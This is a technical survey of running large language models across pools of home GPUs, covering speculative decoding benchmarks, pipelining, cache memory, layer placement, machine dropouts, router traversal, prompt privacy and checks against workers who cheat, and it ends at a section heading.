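For GLM-5.2 on 20 gaming cards, with 25 milliseconds per transfer and 75 milliseconds of computing per token, generating three tokens would take 1.65 seconds without guessing and 0.7 seconds with it. The formula leaves out the trip back to the first machine, the time to make the guesses and the larger messages, so the real gain would be smaller.

Song and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.56 times on programming problems and 2.59 times on school math problems. But they tested models with 8 billion weights on data-center machines with 100 Gb/s InfiniBand links, where delays are typically microseconds. If t₁ is close to zero, both formulas give k × t₀, so they predict no speedup. Most of the measured gain must come from reading a chip's weights once and using them for several tokens, which the formulas leave out. The tests show that guessing works on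 a split model, but they are weak evidence about slow networks.

The highest speeds also depended on a looser rule for accepting guesses. For tokens that seem unimportant, such as punctuation, the software mixes the draft model's probabilities into the large model's before checking the guess. Qwen3-8B normally solved 85.4% of the programming problems. It solved 84.8% at 2.56 times the normal speed, but only 80.5% with a slightly looser setting that ran at 2.62 times. Eagle3, an existing drafting method, was 2.31 times as fast as plain decoding on the same problems.

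How many tokens should the draft model guess? Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delay-Adaptive Speculation Control for Low-Latency Edge-Cloud LLM Inference*, use a standard formula for the average number of tokens per pass. If each guess is right with probability a, regardless of the others, then k guesses produce

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens, including the one that the large model adds.

| Share of guesses that are right | 4 guesses | 8 guesses | Unlimited guesses |
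|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10 |

Extra guesses soon stop helping, because one wrong guess makes the later ones useless. Sun and colleagues prove that the best number of guesses grows only with the logarithm of the delay, so doubling a long delay adds roughly a fixed number of guesses. The 20-card chain spends half a second per pass on the network, so if 80% of guesses are right, it can't exceed 10 tokens per second, even if computing took no time and the number of guesses were unlimited.

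When the delay is short, it may be best to guess very few tokens. Sun and colleagues ran the draft model on a small Jetson board and the large model on an RTX 3090 Ti. A single guess per check was best until the delay reached about 83 milliseconds for one pair of models and 111 for another. Letting the software adjust the number of guesses as the delay changed avoided a loss of 14% to 19% compared with a fixed number.

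### A test over a real connection

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* describes a February 2026 test with a real round trip of about 80 milliseconds. An RTX 3090 ran the first two and last two layers, and a rented A100 data-center card at the other end ran the rest. The guesses came from lookahead decoding, which needs no draft model. It collects short sequences of tokens that the large model produces while working on several future positions at once, and later tries them as guesses.

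| Model | Plain decoding | With guessing | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.3 tokens per second | 9.3 | 1.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 8.0 tokens per second | 8.7 | 1.21 |

These gains of 12% and 9% are small. Most passes produced only one token, and the larger groups of tokens took longer to send and process. At this delay, a pass needed to produce about 1.15 to 1.2 tokens on average to match the speed of plain decoding. Longer sequences of guesses raised the average slightly, to about 1.25, but the longest ones made the system no faster than plain decoding.

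With greedy decoding, both models produced exactly the same tokens with and without guessing on all four test prompts. But the scores used to choose them changed considerably, which the paper attributes to rounding differences from processing tokens in groups.

A good draft model would have helped more, since two to three tokens per pass is common. But any system that waits for each check to finish before starting the next leaves most of the computers in a long chain idle.

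### Sending more guesses before the answer comes back

The draft model can assume that its guesses are right and continue from them without waiting, so the second group of guesses enters the chain while the first is still on its way around. With enough groups in the chain, every machine has work to do, and results arrive steadily as long as the guesses are right.

Butler, Yu and colleagues built an early version, *PipeInfer* (2024), that sends guesses in groups of one to four. When a guess turns out to be wrong, a cancellation signal travels through the chain, and machines skip any work that depended on that guess. On clusters of ordinary processors, PipeInfer generated text up to 2.15 times as fast as a system that waited for each check. The advantage was greatest on old computers connected by Gigabit Ethernet. Cancellation saves computing time, but the coordinator still has to wait for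 a corrected token to go all the way around the chain.

*PipeDec* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), also known as SpecPipe, reduces the number of wrong guesses by sending a tree of guesses with several alternatives for each position. If the draft model gives "Fahrenheit" and "Celsius" similar probabilities of coming next, both can enter the chain, each followed by its own continuations. Each stage works on one level of the tree at a time. When the large model confirms a token, the software removes the branches that don't contain it. If no branch contains the right token, the software clears the tree and starts again.

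Llama 3.1 70B ran 4.46 to 7.79 times as fast this way as in a plain 14-stage chain, and 2.2 to 2.69 times as fast as when the system guessed a tree of tokens and waited for each check to finish. The stages were 14 RTX 3090 cards in two servers joined by 10 Gb/s Ethernet, so most transfers stayed within a server. A separate card ran the 1-billion-weight draft model. Going from seven stages to 14 made the system 1.64 times as fast, but at 21 stages the gains leveled off or reversed because the draft model had to guess further ahead.

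PipeDec's trees would be slow to send over a home connection. They can have 32 alternatives at each level, and sending 32 activations of GLM-5.2 takes 157 milliseconds at 20 Mb/s. Since all the stages advance together, the chain couldn't generate more than about six tokens per second even if every tree contained the right token. With 1 Gb/s of upload, sending would take only about 3 milliseconds, but 32 tokens with randomly chosen experts would need 64% of the experts in each layer. A machine holding four layers would therefore read about 14 GB of weights per step, which takes 21 milliseconds on a good gaming card.

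In *Speculative Pipeline Decoding*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep one token in each stage of the chain and predict only the next token at each step. Their draft module uses the large model's partial results for every token in the chain, which contain more information than the text alone. If the chain has n stages and a fraction α of the steps produce a token, the ideal speedup over one chip is α × n.

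After a wrong guess, the software discards all the tokens in the chain, deletes them from each stage's KV cache, and starts again from the token the large model chose. With Qwen3.5-4B, eight stages and greedy decoding, only about 37% of steps produced a token.

| Stages | Ideal speedup, Qwen3.5-4B | Measured speedup, Qwen3.5-4B | Measured speedup, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.64 | 2.27 | 2.32 |
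| 8 | 3.39 | 2.53 | 2.67 |
| 16 | 3.70 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

Doubling the number of stages from eight to 16 barely raised the ideal speedup and nearly halved the measured gain. Each step has a fixed overhead for communication and checking, which doesn't shrink when each stage has fewer layers. The tests used data-center chips and very small models, and Yu and colleagues expect larger models to come closer to the ideal speedup. Over the internet, though, the overhead would be far higher, and the draft module would have to collect partial results from machines tens of milliseconds away at every step.

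### The cost of a wrong guess

A simple formula gives the speed of a ring with many guesses in flight. Let T be the time for one lap, including computing, and s the time between one guess and the next. After a wrong guess, the coordinator sends the corrected token and a new series of guesses behind it. The first result takes a full lap to come back, and another follows every s seconds until the next wrong guess. If each guess is right with probability a, an average of n = 1 / (1 − a) tokens come back before the next restart, so

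single-stream speed = n / (T + (n − 1) × s)

However fast the draft model is, the speed can't exceed n / T, the same limit as when waiting for each check with unlimited guesses. Starting new checks before earlier ones finish removes most of the time spent on drafting and sending, but a wrong guess still adds a full lap of delay. Once drafting is fast, the speed therefore depends mainly on the number of wrong guesses and the length of the lap.

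### Shard's result with GLM-5.2

The open-source project Shard guessed tokens in advance when it ran GLM-5.2 over the internet on six 96 GB workstation cards. The cards' locations included Nevada, Texas, Minnesota, Missouri and Utah. The coordinator, in Washington state, made the guesses with GLM-4-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights.

leyten measured the speed after each change in June 2026:

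| Version | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 1.87 |
| Guessing, with results returned through the whole chain | 1.99 |
| Results returned directly to the coordinator | 2.94 |
| Many checks in flight | 16.6 |
| Faster draft model | about 30 |

Guessing alone raised the speed by only 6%. One reason is that the draft model took 50 milliseconds per token, and the chain sat idle while it ran. Eight guesses would have taken 0.4 seconds, nearly as long as a plain pass, which took 0.53 seconds.

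The largest gain came from keeping many checks in progress at once, which made the system more than five times as fast. The coordinator kept drafting while earlier guesses traveled around the ring. By leyten's measurements, the network then took about 5% of the time and drafting took 94%.

The next step was therefore to speed up the draft model. Its many small operations took longer to launch than to run, so leyten recorded the whole sequence once and had the graphics card replay it for every token. This cut drafting time from 49.7 to 13.1 milliseconds per token without changing the output.

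If drafting had been the only major source of delay, the faster draft model should have raised the speed from 16.6 to about 54 tokens per second. The actual speed was about 30, probably because slow drafting had hidden much of the network delay, which became noticeable again once drafting was faster.

In a second test, leyten ran gpt-oss-120B on three RTX 4090 cards and increased its speed in several steps, starting from about 18 tokens per second.

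| Version | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Four stages, many checks in flight | 25.8 |
| Three stages with 12 layers each | 28.8 |
| Coordinator moved closer to the other machines | about 40 |

Moving the coordinator shortened the lap from 174 to 102 milliseconds, and the speed rose by almost 40%. Guessing therefore hadn't hidden the delay completely, or the shorter lap would have made no difference. Putting the two speeds into the formula gives about seven tokens between restarts, which means around 86% of the guesses were right. This estimate doesn't depend on how long computing took, provided it was the same in both versions.

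For GLM-5.2, round trips between machines took 22 to 75 milliseconds, so seven one-way trips would take 0.08 to 0.26 seconds, plus computing time. If a lap took 0.2 seconds in total, about 89% of the guesses must have been right to reach 30 tokens per second, or 93% if it took 0.3 seconds. Butler and colleagues found lower rates, between 52% and 79%, for several pairs of models. leyten doesn't report the test prompts, but the text was probably quite predictable.

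leyten also doesn't say whether the machines were in homes or rented from hosting sites, only which states they were in. They were probably rented, because all of them had ports open to incoming connections, and six expensive workstation cards spread across the country are easier to rent than to find in people's homes. If so, the result shows that GLM-5.2 can run at this speed over the public internet, but not that it can do so over ordinary home connections.

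The tests served one user with greedy decoding. leyten publishes the code and a record of each run, which includes the cards' identifiers, the measured delays and a check that the optimized version produced the same tokens. Others could use these to repeat the tests, but it isn't clear whether anyone has done so or reached a higher speed since June.

### Predictable and unpredictable text

Guessing works best when the next words are obvious. A forum post, *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*, compares how well it works on different types of text, using two small desktop computers. The model, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3 with 18 billion active weights, used its built-in module to guess five tokens at a time.

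| Type of text | Tokens per second | Gain over plain decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding, any text | 14.6 | |
| Prose | 19.6 | 34% |
| Code | 24.7 | 69% |
| Structured text | 30.3 | 108% |

In other tests, too, guessing helped more with code than with chat or creative writing. With eight stages, Yu and colleagues measured a speedup of 3.44 times on programming problems for Qwen3.5-9B and 2.01 times on ordinary chat. In the split-inference test, guessing made Mistral NeMo 12B write code 30% faster but slowed its creative writing by 9%. Code repeats indentation, brackets and variable names, so even a simple method often predicts them correctly.

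Random sampling makes guessing harder because the large model no longer always picks the most likely token. With the usual amount of randomness, Yu and colleagues' speedup for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 2.67 to 2.21 times with eight stages and almost disappeared with 16. Yin and colleagues saw only a small loss, but they used a milder sampling setting and a tree with many alternative guesses.

These tests give little evidence about long reasoning traces, which need speed most. Yu and colleagues switched the models' reasoning mode off, and leyten doesn't report testing it. Traces might be easier to predict when they repeat formulas or code than when they explore a new problem.

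### Applying this to a home pool

The next table applies the formula to GLM-5.2. It assumes the draft model takes 13 milliseconds per guess, as in Shard, and runs in the same home as the first machine in the chain. It also assumes direct returns, single-token messages, and no late or lost messages.

| Pool | Time per lap | No guessing | 60% right | 80% right | 90% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
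| 20 gaming cards in one region | 0.575 s | 1.7 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 14 | 24 |
| 20 gaming cards in one city, on good fiber | 0.175 s | 5.7 | 13 | 22 | 34 | 47 |
| 6 workstation cards in one region | 0.225 s | 4.4 | 10 | 18 | 29 | 42 |

NVIDIA's figure of 2.69 tokens per pass for GLM-5.2's built-in module implies that about 74% of the module's guesses are right. At that rate, the regional chain of gaming cards would generate about 6 tokens per second, and the six workstation cards about 15. A separate draft model could do better or worse.

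Guessing tokens in advance takes the chain of gaming cards from well below reading speed to somewhat above it, a big improvement for short answers. The chain still runs below the 30 tokens per second needed for reasoning, even when 95% of the guesses are right. The other two pools can reach that speed on predictable text, but both are hard to assemble.

Sending guesses one at a time also makes better use of a slow upload than sending them in groups. Sending one activation every 13 milliseconds takes less than 8 Mb/s. In the regional chain, a system that sent four guesses together with the current token, then waited for the check before sending more, would spend 0.9 seconds per pass on transfers at 20 Mb/s. Including the time for drafting and extra computing, it would write about 3 tokens per second if 80% of guesses were right, compared with 8 when sending guesses one at a time.

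### Can software make wrong guesses cheaper?

In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), the draft model works out continuations for several possible results of a check while that check is still running. If one of those results comes back, the next guesses are ready immediately. In a home pool, this would save some drafting time after a wrong guess, but the new guesses would still have to pass through all the pool's computers to be checked.

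A tree of guesses can avoid some restarts. Suppose 80% of first guesses are right, and the draft model's second choice is right in half of the remaining cases. If the chain processed both choices and their continuations, restarts would happen half as often, as if 90% of guesses were right. The regional chain of gaming cards would speed up from 8 to 14 tokens per second.

But the software can't follow both choices at every position. With a new guess entering that chain every 13 milliseconds, about 44 guesses are moving through it at once. Following two choices at just ten of those positions would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, continuations. The software would have to pick the few most likely branches, and each extra branch would use more upload bandwidth and require reading more weights.

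The draft model's location also matters. To relieve busy data centers, *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) moved much of the drafting to a different data center from the large model. Over half of the drafting steps could move this way, but after a wrong guess the remote draft model needed a full round trip to get back in sync. To avoid stalls, a second copy of the draft model next to the large one took over when the software predicted that the remote guesses would arrive too late. A home pool can avoid the extra trip because a draft model is small enough to run next to the coordinator.

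### How much work goes to waste

Guessing tokens in advance can give one user high speed, but it wastes a lot of work. If 80% of guesses are right, the regional chain of gaming cards restarts about every 0.63 seconds. In that time it sends out 48 tokens and keeps five. The other 43 use electricity on every machine that processes them, and their activations take up upload capacity, though cancellation signals can prevent some of this waste.

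Guessing ahead for a single user mainly uses extra electricity, because the machines would otherwise be idle. If there are several users, the pool could process their tokens instead. *AsymSpec* (2026) does this with a draft model and a large model at opposite ends of a network. While one user's guesses wait to be checked, the draft model works on another user's conversation. It never builds on guesses that the large model hasn't confirmed, so an error in one group of guesses can't invalidate a later group, but each user still waits for the network.

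Yin and colleagues likewise expect that a plain chain would produce more text in total than PipeDec if there were enough memory for many conversations, because the guesses that speed up one conversation take machine time away from the others.

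## How much total work can a pool of changing, mismatched machines do?

In the regional chain of 20 gaming cards, each card computes for less than 4 of the 575 milliseconds that a token takes to go around. If there is only one user, the card can spend the rest of that time only on guesses at later tokens, most of which are discarded. Serving many users lets it work on other conversations while it waits.

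### Many conversations at once

Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on ten RTX 3090 cards, first for one user and then for ten. One user received 1.65 tokens per second. Ten users received 1.17 each, so the total rose about sevenfold, to 11.7. With 100 Mb/s connections and a 100-millisecond round trip, the total for ten users fell to 3.4. Delay caused most of that drop, because the slower connections alone still allowed 10.5. The same ten conversations were simply spending longer on the road:

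total tokens per second = conversations in progress / time per lap

A longer lap therefore needs more conversations to produce the same total output. About 150 conversations would keep every card busy in the 20-card chain running GLM-5.2, but two limits make that hard to achieve.

One limit is upload speed. A 20 Mb/s connection can send about 200 activations per second, so the chain can process at most about 200 tokens per second, however many users it has. Prompt tokens count toward this limit, so if users send as many new tokens as they receive, the chain can generate at most about 100 per second.

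The other limit is memory for the KV cache. Four layers of the 4-bit model take up 22 GB of a 24 GB card, and the software's working space leaves roughly 1 GB for the cache. At 4.6 KB per token, that holds about 217,000 tokens, shared among all conversations.

| Length of each conversation | Conversations that fit | Total tokens per second | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 217 | about 200 | upload speed |
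| 10,000 tokens | 21 | 37 | cache memory |
| 100,000 tokens | 2 | 3.5 | cache memory |

Filling each card with as many layers as possible gives one user the shortest chain, but it is a poor choice for total output. Sun, He and colleagues, in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, reserve cache space before they assign any layers:

layers per machine = memory / (size of one layer + cache per conversation × conversations)

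For 100 conversations of 10,000 tokens, the result rounds down to three layers per card instead of four, so GLM-5.2 needs 26 cards instead of 20. Each card then has about 6.5 GB for the cache, enough for almost 190 conversations. The extra cards lengthen the lap from 0.575 to 0.725 seconds, which slows each user from 1.7 to 1.4 tokens per second, but total output rises from 37 tokens per second to the upload limit of about 200.

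In tests based on the Petals software, this method of placing layers and choosing routes cut the average time per token by 60% to 80% compared with Petals' own rules. Part of the gain came from running out of memory less often. The tests used A100 data-center cards, some split into smaller virtual cards, and a simulator for larger networks.

### Is a longer chain worth the delay?

Prime Intellect, which wants to use pools for bulk work such as generating training data, argues that long chains usually don't pay. Suppose one machine has room for B conversations and needs a certain step time to run the whole model once for all of them. A chain of N machines has room for N × B conversations but adds N transfers to every lap. It produces more than the single machine if

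N × B / (N × delay + step time) > B / step time

For a long chain, this simplifies to

step time > delay

Prime Intellect puts typical step times below 20 milliseconds and designs for a delay of 100, so lengthening the chain would reduce the total.

By this rule, adding machines does help for GLM-5.2 on gaming cards, because a step takes about 75 milliseconds and a transfer within a region takes 25. Assuming that N machines hold N times as many conversations also underestimates capacity when the weights nearly fill the memory. By Prime Intellect's figures, doubling a card's memory from 40 GB to 80 GB raises the number of full-length Llama-2 13B conversations it can hold from three to 15.

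But the inequality compares the chain with one machine, not with N machines that each run their own copy. If the model fit on each machine, separate copies would always produce more, so a chain makes sense only when the model doesn't fit.

Prime Intellect also argues that splitting a batch into smaller groups, or microbatches, gains nothing during decoding. Suppose four cards have room for 40 conversations. If all 40 pass through the cards as one batch, each card is idle three-quarters of the time. Four groups of ten keep every card busy, but a card takes about as long to process ten conversations as 40, because it reads the same weights either way. Both schedules therefore produce 40 tokens in the time it takes one group to pass through all four cards.

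This holds when the network adds no waiting and memory fixes the number of conversations. But microbatches help on slow connections, because a card can compute one group while sending another. Chen and colleagues split 32 conversations into two groups of 16 on three machines running LLaMA-30B. Total throughput rose by 5% with 250 Mb/s links, 18% with 125 Mb/s and 40% with 20 Mb/s. At 500 Mb/s and above, the software turned splitting off.

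With compression as well, BloomBee reached 67 tokens per second at 20 Mb/s, 1.76 times as many as Petals. Each conversation got about two tokens per second. Without compression, the same links could carry activations for around 190 tokens per second, so even the improved system used only about a third of their capacity. Chen and colleagues emulated the slow links inside a cluster, where machines don't drop out and no other household traffic shares the connection.

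### Moving the cache to main memory

If graphics memory limits the number of conversations, a system can keep most of the cache in each computer's ordinary memory and move it onto the graphics card just before use. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for offline work, such as processing a large set of documents overnight, where only the total amount of work done matters.

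The card sets aside two shared areas. While it computes one microbatch with the cache in the first area, it copies the previous microbatch's cache out of the second and loads the next one's into it. Then the areas swap roles. If M is the card's total cache space, G the size of one shared area and K the number of microbatches, each microbatch can use

(M − 2G) / K + G

instead of M / K. With 8 GB of cache space and six microbatches, an even division gives each one 1.3 GB, while two shared areas of 2 GB raise that to 2.7 GB. With 60 microbatches, the figures are 0.13 and 2.07 GB. The number of microbatches can therefore grow with the delay without making each one tiny. The largest useful shared area is the amount of data that the card can load during one computing step.

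DeServe then adds enough microbatches to fill the waiting time. Four machines need four microbatches if there is no delay between them, and six if each transfer takes half as long as a computing step.

Wu and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 70B on Google Cloud machines in the eastern and western United States, 58.4 milliseconds apart, and simulated other delays within one region. Prompts and answers averaged 256 tokens each. The table shows output tokens per second. The middle column shows results for DeServe's software without the cache swapping and extra microbatches.

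| Delay | vLLM, pipeline | DeServe, basic | DeServe, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ms | 89 | 195 | 445 |
| 16 ms, simulated | 69 | 182 | 459 |
| 58.4 ms, real | 37 | 138 | 434 |
| 64 ms, simulated | 36 | 134 | 457 |
| 256 ms, simulated | | | 443 |

Going from one region to two reduced the full version's output by only 2%, compared with 58% for vLLM. Delay hardly affects total throughput when there are enough conversations and enough memory to hold them.

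The paper's headline speedup of 6.7 to 12.6 times is less informative, because DeServe was already five times as fast as vLLM's pipeline with under 1 millisecond of network delay. vLLM's tensor-parallel mode, which failed to run across the two regions, produced 253 tokens per second within one region. Comparing DeServe with its own basic version is fairer. The two changes DeServe adds to that version multiplied output by 2.3 without delay and by 3.1 across the country, so larger batches account for most of the gain.

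Large batches worked well partly because Llama 3 70B is dense. A decoding step took 67 milliseconds for one conversation and 89 milliseconds for 128 conversations. GLM-5.2 would gain less from large batches because different conversations use different experts.

The cloud machines also had far better connections than most homes. When the system processes 434 prompt tokens and writes 434 output tokens per second, about 114 Mb/s of activations cross each boundary between machines. With 20 Mb/s of upload bandwidth, the same system would write about 76 tokens per second.

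In theory, cache swapping suits a home chain running GLM-5.2. A 10,000-token conversation needs 46 MB of cache on a card that holds four of the model's layers. A PCIe 4.0 slot, which connects the card to main memory at about 32 GB per second, moves that much in 1.4 milliseconds, less than the 3.75 milliseconds the card spends computing. With 16 GB of spare main memory in each computer, the 20-card chain could hold over 300 such conversations and reach its upload limit without extra cards.

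### Placing layers on mismatched machines

A full pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose 19 homes upload at 100 Mb/s and one at 10 Mb/s. A single user would barely notice the slow home, which adds 9 milliseconds to a half-second lap. But it can forward only about 100 activations per second, while each of the others can forward 1,000, so it may cut the pool's total throughput by 90%. As with long prompts, putting the slow home last in the chain solves the problem. If two homes are slow, only one can go last, so the other has to be used elsewhere or left out.

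Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, divide the problem into placing the layers and choosing a route for each request. When placing layers, their software keeps each chain within one region and uses as few machines per chain as possible. An extra machine in a chain adds a transfer to every token, while an extra chain lets the pool serve more requests. The software picks the number of complete chains, k, with the highest score:

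kᵅ / (computing time + average machines per chain × delay)

The exponent α sets how much an additional chain is worth. For example, a region might have six 96 GB workstation cards and 20 gaming cards, all available for GLM-5.2. With α = 1, one chain of workstation cards scores 4.4 and two chains, averaging 13 machines each, score 5.0, so the software would use all 26 cards. With α = 0.5, the two chains score only 3.5, so the gaming cards would stay idle.

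Within a chain, faster cards get more layers. If one of three cards is twice as fast as the others, it takes 32 of a model's 64 layers and the others take 16 each. If the fast card has room for only 24, the others take 20 each. In a chain of 24 GB cards running GLM-5.2, the split can't vary much, because every card needs to hold about four layers for the model to fit.

Every second or two, each machine publishes its current speed and its delay to other machines. When a request arrives, the software searches for the fastest path from the first layer to the last. The path can combine machines from different chains, as long as their layers join without gaps. The path stays fixed for the session because those machines hold the KV cache. For 256 cards, placing the layers takes 9 milliseconds and choosing a path takes 7.

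*Parallax* reports tests on five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 machines in separate data centers, connected by public networks with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. Its abstract calls these "real volunteer nodes", but although the tests used consumer cards and real internet routes, they did not include home connections or owners who might switch their machines off.

The tests compared Parallax with HexGen, an earlier system for mismatched graphics cards that combines tensor and pipeline parallelism and fixes the division of work in advance. Running Qwen3-32B at 16 bits, Parallax completed up to 0.40 requests per second, 3.6 times HexGen's 0.11. Across all tests, Parallax averaged 1.58 times HexGen's rate. In one test at 8 bits, where the model takes up half as much memory, Parallax completed 0.43 requests per second and HexGen 0.33.

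Tong and colleagues also report latency up to 3.2 times lower than HexGen's. They define latency as the response time for a whole request but give the values in milliseconds. At that scale, the average request would take about as long as an RTX 5090 needs to read the model's weights once, for a single token, so the unit is probably seconds. The ratios don't depend on the unit, but the absolute figures don't show how quickly a user would see each word.

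### When a machine leaves

Owners restart their computers, start games and lose their connections. If each machine leaves with probability q in a given hour, independently of the others, a chain of N machines stays complete for that hour with probability

(1 − q)ᴺ

| Chance that a machine leaves within an hour | 6 machines | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 82% |
| 2% | 89% | 67% |
| 5% | 74% | 36% |
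| 10% | 53% | 12% |

If each machine has a 5% chance of dropping out per hour, a 20-machine chain loses about one machine an hour. A 10,000-token reasoning trace at 1.7 tokens per second takes 96 minutes, and the chance of finishing it without an interruption is only 19%.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports how often machines left a 40-day run that trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet, mostly on consumer graphics cards. There were 669 joins and 607 departures among the 330 contributed machines, or one departure every 95 minutes across the pool. If an average of 100 machines were online, each had about a 0.6% chance of leaving in a given hour, and a chain of 20 would have lasted an hour without a departure 88% of the time. People who sign up for a training run probably leave their machines on longer than typical owners of gaming computers would.

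When a machine drops out, its part of the KV cache for every conversation in progress is also lost. In Petals, the user's computer stores the inputs, so the replacement machine can rebuild that part by processing them all at once, like a prompt. Decoding then continues from the same token, and the other machines keep their caches.

Borzunov and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones on a four-stage chain running a small version of BLOOM. They made each transfer fail with a set probability and measured speed in tokens per second on 1,024-token sequences.

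| Method | No failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again after a failure | 15.5 | 0.48 | not finished in an hour |
| Keep no cache, recompute everything | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals: rebuild the lost part | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a 1,024-token sequence has about four failures, because each token passes through four stages. When nothing failed, Petals' method was somewhat slower than ordinary caching, which the developers attributed to its less mature software.

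All four cards were in one computer, so resending the inputs took almost no time. Between homes, resending the inputs for one 10,000-token GLM-5.2 conversation takes 49 seconds at 20 Mb/s. If the lost machine was serving 20 such conversations for different users, the replacement has to receive 2.5 GB, which takes at least 98 seconds with a 200 Mb/s download.

The replacement must also have the right weights already, because downloading 22 GB takes 15 minutes at 200 Mb/s. A pool can keep a second machine ready for every block of layers. If machines drop out independently at 5% an hour, the chance of losing both machines in a pair within an hour is 0.25%. The chance that all 20 pairs keep at least one machine for that hour is then 95%, compared with 36% that 20 machines without backups all stay. This takes twice as many machines, though the spares can serve their own conversations in the meantime.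 Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, warn that real failures are correlated. A power cut or a provider's outage can disconnect both machines in a pair, so it helps to choose them from different networks.

Over a day, the number of machines can change so much that the pool has to reassign the model's layers. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 servers for a 70-layer model, with 100 to 110 online at the busiest times and as few as 15 at the quietest. When servers chose layers at random, the pool could rarely form a complete chain of layers. When only new arrivals chose layers based on what the pool needed, gaps opened as other servers left. When every server checked once a minute whether to change layers, total throughput stayed within about 10% to 15% of the best possible most of the time. Servers moved only if the total would improve by a set margin, such as 20%,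 because a server that changes layers loses its cache.

### Getting through home routers

Home routers block unsolicited connections, so two home computers can't connect directly without a workaround. The usual one is hole punching. Both computers first connect to a relay, a third machine that anyone can reach, and learn each other's public address through it. They then send messages to each other at nearly the same moment. Each router lets the incoming message through because a message has just gone out to the address it came from.

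*Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works across 4.4 million attempts from more than 85,000 networks in 167 countries. About 70% of attempts succeeded when the computers had already found a relay and their public addresses, and 97.6% of the successful connections worked on the first try. The main obstacle is a type of router that uses a different public port for each destination, so other computers can't use the port that the relay sees.

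At a 70% success rate, about six of the 20 links in a randomly ordered chain would fail. If links fail independently, the chance that all 20 would work is less than one in a thousand. But the pool can choose the order, and each machine needs a working link only to the next one. A machine whose router blocks hole punching can still sit between two that accept incoming connections.

For the remaining pairs, a relay has to carry the activations. The relays that Trautwein and colleagues studied are only for setting up connections and limit how much data they forward, so a pool needs its own. The Mesh LLM software has two in different regions so that machines have one nearby, according to Rae McKelvey's *Mesh LLM* (2026), a post on the blog of the networking library iroh. If a relay adds 20 milliseconds to each of six links, every lap takes 0.12 seconds longer, which reduces a single user's speed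 in the regional chain by about 17%. At full load, those six links would send 120 Mb/s through the relay, and someone would have to pay for that bandwidth.

### Who can read the prompt?

Encryption protects activations as they travel between homes, but each machine has to decrypt them to do its work. The decrypted activations aren't readable as text, but because the model's weights are public, the machine's owner can search for the text that would have produced them.

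*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack in which one machine in a chain reconstructs the prompt using only the activations that the previous machine sends it. In the hardest case tested, the attack recovered 88.4% of the prompt's tokens correctly. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also reconstructs prompts from the data that passes between machines. The finished answer contains clues to the prompt too. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker at the end of the chain who tries to work out the prompt from a single output.

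In a 20-machine chain, any of 20 strangers could try to read a user's data. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or set up a private pool. Lin and Zhang would send outside machines only jobs that users have agreed to let others read. Hardware that hides data from its owner could eventually help, but most home computers can't do this for work on graphics processors today.

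### How can a pool catch wrong results?

A machine may return bad results because it is faulty or because its owner wants the same pay for less work. The owner could, for instance, run a smaller model or make up numbers. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an informational draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists fabricated outputs, late answers and free-riding among the threats an open pool has to handle.

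Checking a model's answer takes a lot of computation, because the obvious way to do it is to compute the answer again. Lin and Zhang contrast this with Bitcoin, where the work is hard to do but easy to verify. Borzunov and colleagues suggest that users could send the same request through two separate chains and compare the results, which halves the pool's useful output. They also propose sending test requests that look like ordinary ones, so that a dishonest server can't tell when it is being tested. Cryptographic proofs can also verify answers, but Wu and colleagues consider the amount of computation they require still very high.

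Lin and Zhang's solution is to check very little and make cheating costly. The pool holds back each worker's pay for a week and picks jobs for checking only after the worker has delivered them. A worker caught cheating loses everything it is owed. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of a check × chance that a check catches it × pay held back ≥ gain from cheating

If a worker does 2,000 jobs a day, the pool owes it pay for 14,000 jobs after a week. If cheating saves at most one job's pay and a check catches cheating 90% of the time, checking one job in 12,600 is enough. With a safety factor of two, that is about one check every three days. A busier worker has more pay to lose, so it needs the same number of checks per day.

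This calculation assumes that workers respond to money and that checkers don't collude with them. The test must also be reliable, because a false alarm would cost an honest worker a week's pay. If honest workers will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income this way, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.9%. This is hard to achieve because two honest workers' machines can produce slightly different numbers, and sometimes different words, if they have different graphics cards or group requests differently.

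Lin and Zhang designed their scheme for models that fit on one card. In a chain, a wrong answer could come from any member, and repeating the whole answer would occupy another 20 machines. Checking one member at a time would take less computing. Another machine with the same four layers could process the recorded inputs in one pass and compare the results with what the first machine sent on. For 10,000 tokens, that means keeping and transferring 123 MB of inputs and another 123 MB of outputs. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences, so an owner who saves memory by storing the weights at lower precision might still pass.

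## How does a pooled model compare with a data center, one desktop, or many small models?

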